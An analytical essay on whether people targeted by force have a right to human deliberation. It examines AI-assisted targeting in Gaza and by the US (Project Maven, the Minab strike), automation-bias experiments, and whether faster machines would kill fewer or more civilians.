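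Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of bombing, or about 430 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 71 hours of work a day, which six commanders could do in twelve-hour shifts, so the pace alone does not show whether commanders deliberated. Ben Daniel argues that a human signature on each strike means very little when an army produces targets by the thousand, and that the law misses the overall result because it examines attacks one at a time. A right to deliberation has the same limitation, since thousands of strikes could each pass the test and together destroy a city.

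*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Witnesses also have reason to keep quiet. *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Israel's prime minister ordered the authorities to identify and prosecute the people who had appeared in the film.

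A log could provide evidence of deliberation by showing which documents an officer opened, how long they stayed open, and how many names she rejected. A low rejection rate may mean that the software is good or that she is not paying attention. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners see. An army could do the same in training by adding names it knows to be wrong and counting how many its officers catch.

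### The police robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a demonstration. The police cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him for hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, then approved a plan to fix explosives to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. Officers steered the robot close to Johnson by remote control and set off the charge, killing him.

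People made every decision in this killing, although a robot delivered the force. Brown was an identified person who had information about this man, time to consider it and full authority to refuse. The explosion followed soon after his decision, and he publicly explained his reasons. The killing passes the test easily, as it should, because the right concerns human decisions rather than the use of robots.

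Killing Johnson may still have been wrong if it was not a last resort. Critics asked whether the police could have kept waiting, since he was trapped, or sent the robot in with something less deadly. Brown said that the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge any officers in 2018. The right to deliberation does not help settle that argument, because the police had already given Johnson all the deliberation the right could require.

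### When there is no time

A soldier who comes under fire from a window and shoots back within a second has hardly any time to examine information, but it would be absurd to say that she has violated the gunman's rights. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court told judges to take account of the split-second decisions that police officers have to make. A right to deliberation needs a similar exception when waiting would probably get somebody killed.

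Everyone near a front line is in danger, so a loose exception would cover the whole war. The exception could apply only when the particular target poses the danger now and the state did not itself create the shortage of time. The law on searches is again a model, since American police may enter a home without a warrant if somebody inside is in danger, but not if they created the emergency by breaking the law. An army that chooses to work through hundreds of names a day cannot use having only 20 seconds for each as an excuse. By Abraham's account, most of the people on the list were at home with their families when the bombs fell, and few can have been about to kill anyone in the next minute.

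Real emergencies are often less clear. In June 2024 Israeli forces rescued Noa Argamani and other hostages from central Gaza, and a rescue vehicle got stuck on the way out. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the army had only minutes to save the people inside. The newspaper's sources admitted that the army made more mistakes about nearby civilians than it would have if the operation had gone to plan, but said those involved still had considerable discretion. Gaza's Health Ministry counted 274 Palestinian dead, a figure Israel disputed. The exception would probably cover the decisions made in those minutes. But a vehicle can break down in any raid, and the planners could have considered beforehand how much fire they would use around a crowded market if it did. As in *McCann*, a court could examine the planning even if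 it excused the people who fired.

A fleeting target is a harder case. Suppose a drone crew sees a militant leader who will disappear into a tunnel in two minutes. He may order an attack tomorrow, but he threatens nobody now, so the exception does not apply. If officers have already studied his file, two minutes may be enough to confirm who he is and see who is near him. If they have not, the right requires them to let him go, and people may die as a result.

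With these limits, the right would not affect most firefights or the defence of ships against missiles. It would still apply to planned air strikes, munitions that search for targets for hours, border guns and nearly all police operations in which there is time to plan. These are also the cases where software is most likely to replace human judgement. Whether the right had any effect in practice would depend on who reviews claims of emergency. The warrant rule still works despite its exceptions because a judge can later throw out the evidence, but after an air strike abroad there is seldom a judge, and the army usually decides whether it had time to think.

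## Would faster machines make fewer deadly mistakes?

A right to deliberation could lead to more deaths if machines working alone made fewer mistakes in planned strikes than people do. Those who expect this usually think that machines recognize targets more accurately, act sooner, and feel neither fear nor anger. A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. One that feels no fear or anger may still mistake a farmer for a fighter, and if it is also fast, it may repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices.

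### Recognizing the target

Soldiers do attack the wrong targets. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller attribute nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification. They also note that friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed.

These figures are shares of losses, however, and do not measure how often soldiers err. Other causes destroyed only eight American vehicles in 1991, so the 27 lost to friendly fire made up most of the total. To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how often crews fired at the right target or rightly held their fire. The estimate that soldiers misidentified the target in 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq has the same limitation.

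Experiments can measure errors directly, though only in a laboratory. Heller describes a series in which Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed police officers pictures of men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. The officers mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. They were equally good at telling guns from phones whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In another experiment, students holding a gun were more likely to think the person in the picture had one.

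The accuracy figures for machines are no better a guide to war, because the ones Heller cited came from companies selling civilian products. Schwarz and Renic add that software for recognizing human actions struggles with bad weather, poor images and unfamiliar camera angles, and that developers have too few recordings of real violence to train it on. They expect more data and better hardware to solve some of these problems. Their doubts are therefore about the systems available when they wrote, and only new tests can show how many still apply.

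Even a true accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a camera scans 1,000 people in a market, 20 of whom carry guns, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both the armed and the unarmed people. It will flag 19 people with guns and 49 without, so nearly three quarters of the people it flags are unarmed. Human commanders make a similar mistake. Heller recounts a RAND Corporation scenario in which a commander hears that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof. He destroys such a Jeep and kills civilians, because he never asked how many cars in the area looked like that.

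Trabucco and Heller wrote that nobody had yet systematically compared soldiers with machines, and they proposed a way to do it. Researchers would break each legal rule into separate mental tasks and test soldiers and machines on each one. To spare a civilian truck carrying building supplies, for example, an attacker has to recognize that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. A machine with a camera may easily do the first two tasks, but a tarpaulin over the load could prevent both the machine and a soldier from identifying what the truck is carrying.

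*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) describes an attack that shows how much depends on these later steps. It took place in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Project Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and made an attack possible, but did not help anyone find out who was inside.

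The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from Airwars, an organization that records civilian harm. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

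We can't attribute this rise to the software, because the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would spare civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Still, the figures count against the claim that the software made strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the looser rules. Even if they could, people approve the targets that Maven finds, so the results would not show how a machine would perform alone.

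### Acting sooner

The evidence that software speeds up targeting is much better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

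Speed can protect civilians. A weapon that strikes a rocket launcher at once may stop it from firing at a town, or hit it before it drives into a crowded street. An army can also use the time it saves to check each target more carefully, but it can instead attack more targets and spend no longer checking each one.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the US government. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the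 site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human made the final decision.

If these reports are right, acting quickly brought no important benefit at Minab. The school could not move, so the army could have looked at a recent photograph before the war began. Having a human involved did not save the children either, and we do not know what that person was shown or how long they spent on it.

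Quick decisions are harder to avoid in air defence because the attacker sets the pace. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The captain had less than four minutes to decide what it was. He mistook it for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

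Heller uses the case to show how people misuse good information. The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Some of them raised the possibility that it was civilian, but the captain already suspected an attack and did not take that possibility seriously enough. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. Heller's narrower claim is safer, because a climbing aircraft could also be a fighter. Measuring altitude correctly is not the same as identifying the aircraft, so the case does not prove that Aegis would have held its fire if nobody had been in charge.

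Automation contributed to deadly mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and technical failures that began with the system's automated tracking and its method for recognizing friendly aircraft. The computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile. Established practice favoured the automated settings, which made it harder for the crews to correct the mistake, although a moment's reflection might have reminded them that almost everything in the sky was friendly.

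A rule that crews must trust the computer might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have been enough in either case. The captain of the *Vincennes* made the decision himself and got it wrong. Both crews lacked a reliable way to tell, within a few minutes or less, whether the computer was wrong this time.

### Fear, anger and fatigue

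The third supposed advantage has the most experimental support. Heller describes a study in which Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and asked them to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The officers' error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20%, so they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. In another study, anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%.

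Tiredness has similar effects. Rolf Larsen found that 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In simulated combat, little sleep and extreme weather impaired the mental performance of experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have. American soldiers who were angry were more likely to hit or kick civilians.

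A machine has none of these weaknesses and, like the police robot in the stairwell, it can wait. These are good reasons to keep frightened and exhausted people away from the trigger, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to a machine. A robot that a person controls from a safe distance can wait just as long, and its operator, though she may be tired or under pressure, is not afraid for her life.

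Remote operators can still make deadly mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after its operators followed a car for hours. An Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The military was expecting a suicide bomber in a car of that model at that location, so the operators discounted signs to the contrary, including the presence of a nutrition charity. They had time, information about this particular car and the power to hold back, so on those points the strike would have passed the test for deliberation despite killing innocent people.

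Most of the biases that Heller lists affect quick, intuitive thinking, which is one reason he wants people to certify weapons before a battle instead of controlling them during it. Someone who programs or launches an autonomous weapon can reason slowly, whereas someone who approves its targets during a battle has to rely on instinct. This is a strong argument against hurried approvals, but a much weaker one against approvals of planned strikes, where people can reason slowly and, unlike the programmer, look at the latest pictures before firing.

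### Whether a human check helps

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on how people use such advice. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

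People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% among those least familiar with AI, 29% among those in the middle and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the way beginners in many fields overestimate what they know. An army might therefore do harm by giving its officers only a brief introduction to targeting software, though the experiment doesn't show what a course would do, because the researchers measured existing knowledge and taught nothing. Changing an answer was also sometimes right, because the advice was often correct.

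Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, against 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was human.

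The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, from which Kahn and colleagues infer that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably far too high. They say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds. Their analysis includes 516 rounds. It therefore seems to include nearly all the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and in those rounds, keeping a correct first answer is not a rejection of advice.

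The result about wrong advice is more solid, and it is encouraging for supporters of a human check. However, it comes from cadets looking at pictures with nobody's life at stake, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and in the easier rounds they could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice. An officer who receives a list of names has neither advantage. The experiment therefore suggests that officers should judge the evidence before they see the machine's recommendation.

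More accurate software may make human checkers worse at catching its mistakes. Heller cites research showing that people scrutinize a system less when it is consistently accurate, as do Kahn and colleagues. Suppose a program is wrong about one in 1,000 targets and an officer reviews 80 an hour, the rate that press reports give for Maven. She will meet a mistake about once every 12.5 hours of work, and few people could stay alert for that long. But she is also less necessary when the program makes so few mistakes.

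Heller doubts that training can solve this. He cites American and Canadian military reviews that found little benefit from warning people about their biases, and an experiment in which experienced naval air-defence officers made the same errors as trainees. The West Point results are some evidence that training helps. They do not prove it, because the cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues allow for this in their estimates, but they cannot rule out other differences between people who choose a military academy and people who don't.

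Software can also check human decisions. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, the American command responsible for the Middle East responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. If a person must choose the target and the software can only flag possible errors, the person targeted still gets a human decision, and there is another chance to catch a mistake. This works best when the human and the software make different mistakes. If both rely on the same old satellite image, both are likely to misidentify the school as a barracks.

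### Fewer mistakes per attack, more attacks

An army that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still make more mistakes in total if it attacks more often. The following invented numbers illustrate this. A wrongful attack here means one on people who were not lawful targets.

| | People decide | Machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a month | 100 | 300 |
| Share that are wrongful | 6% | 3% |
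| Wrongful attacks | 6 | 9 |

The machines halve the error rate but triple the number of attacks, so they make three more wrongful attacks than people would. In general, machines reduce the number of wrongful attacks only if they cut the error rate by a larger factor than they increase the number of attacks. These machines would break even at 200 attacks, or at 300 attacks if their error rate fell to 2%.

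Greater speed need not lead to more attacks. If the commander only wants to destroy 94 lawful targets, people need 100 attacks and make 6 mistakes, while machines need about 97 and make 3. The number of mistakes therefore depends largely on whether the army stops when it has achieved its aim or keeps going because each further attack takes little effort. An officer who checked the machines' 300 proposals would also reduce the number of mistakes. She would only have to catch three of the nine to bring the total back to six.

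Suppose that each wrongful attack kills two civilians, so that people kill 12 and machines kill 18. Suppose also that the enemy is firing rockets at a town. While officers consider their targets, five launchers that a machine would have destroyed in time each kill two residents. In total, 22 civilians die if people decide and 18 if machines do. Using machines leads to fewer civilian deaths whenever human delay allows more than six.

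The same machines can therefore be better in one war and worse in another. The result depends on error rates, but also on how many attacks each side makes, how many people die in a typical mistake, and how many die while someone deliberates. Arguments about accuracy usually leave out the last three. The number of attacks mattered in Somalia, where strikes became more than twice as frequent and also more likely to harm civilians. Together, these changes roughly tripled the minimum number of deaths.

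### How many lives could outweigh the right

If machines did kill fewer people wrongly, a supporter of the right would have to say whether the right still held. Trabucco and Heller think banning such machines would mean preferring "more death to less death" merely because humans do the killing. Heyns was willing to accept more deaths, and someone who treats the right as absolute must accept any number of them.

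One defence of an absolute right is that a state is responsible first for the people it kills itself. In the rocket example, the enemy killed the ten residents of the town, while the army killed everyone who died in its own wrongful attacks. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save. But this defence fails when machines make fewer mistakes in the same number of attacks. If people would make six wrongful attacks and machines three, the army kills all the victims in both cases, and it kills more people by insisting on a human decision.

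It also matters who would bear the added risk. Imagine a woman who lives beside a road that an army often attacks. Suppose her chance of being killed by mistake this year is 6 in 10,000 if people decide when to attack and 3 in 10,000 if machines do. She would probably choose the machines. An enemy soldier on the same road might choose differently, since either a person or a machine may lawfully kill him, but only a person might take pity on him. An absolute right to human deliberation would therefore put her at greater risk so that he can have a human decision. This is hard to justify to her, especially since, unlike him, she is not fighting.

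The right could instead give way above a threshold. This idea is a form of threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they do somewhat more good than harm, but not if the stakes are high enough. The law already treats some procedures this way. A state may not lock up a suspected burglar without a hearing just to prevent a few burglaries, but if a deadly disease is spreading, it may quarantine people first and hear them later. Shany and Shereshevsky similarly say that a dramatic improvement could override their case for human control.

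They do not say how large a dramatic improvement would be, and a percentage alone would be a poor measure. Cutting wrongful attacks from two in a million to one in a million halves them but saves almost nobody, while a cut from 6% to 5% is proportionally smaller but prevents 100 wrongful attacks in every 10,000. A sensible threshold would therefore be based on how many more people would be likely to die if a human made the decision in a particular kind of operation. No theory determines that number, so governments would have to agree on one, and any figure will look arbitrary close to the line, as speed limits do. They could set it higher for policing than for war, because the police claim to protect the people they might shoot.

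Someone who rejects the right, as Heller does, can still want people to make the decision wherever this saves lives. Heller disagrees with those who believe in a threshold about how much a human decision matters when it saves nobody, and measuring accuracy cannot settle that.

A trial could still narrow the dispute by giving the same scenes to three groups: soldiers alone, machines alone, and machines with a person who can refuse. The scenes would have to include bad weather, fighters in civilian clothes and places new to the software. Researchers would count wrongful attacks, lawful targets missed and the time each decision took. They would need about 750 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 6% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group's 750 decisions would be nearly five times the number of strikes Airwars counted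 in Somalia in the two years after Maven arrived.

A trial cannot reproduce combat, so an army could also run the software silently during real operations, recording what it would have attacked while people made the decisions. Nobody would die because of the software's mistakes. It would be hard to find out afterwards who was a civilian. The US military and the surviving passenger at Barisha still disagree about who was in that vehicle, and if the army alone settles such cases, its assumptions will affect the measured error rate for both people and machines. Independent investigators would need access to the sites and the recordings.

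If the machines made far fewer mistakes than both of the other groups, and did not lead the army to attack much more often, someone who believes the right has a threshold should let them act alone in that setting. If the group with a human veto did best, an opponent of the right should still want the veto, for the sake of civilians. Error rates would not change the mind of someone who thinks the right is absolute, but records of how officers use their time might. If the records showed that officers almost never looked at the evidence before approving a strike, she would have to admit that the people they killed had not received the deliberation she thinks they were owed, and that her rule had led to other deaths without securing it.
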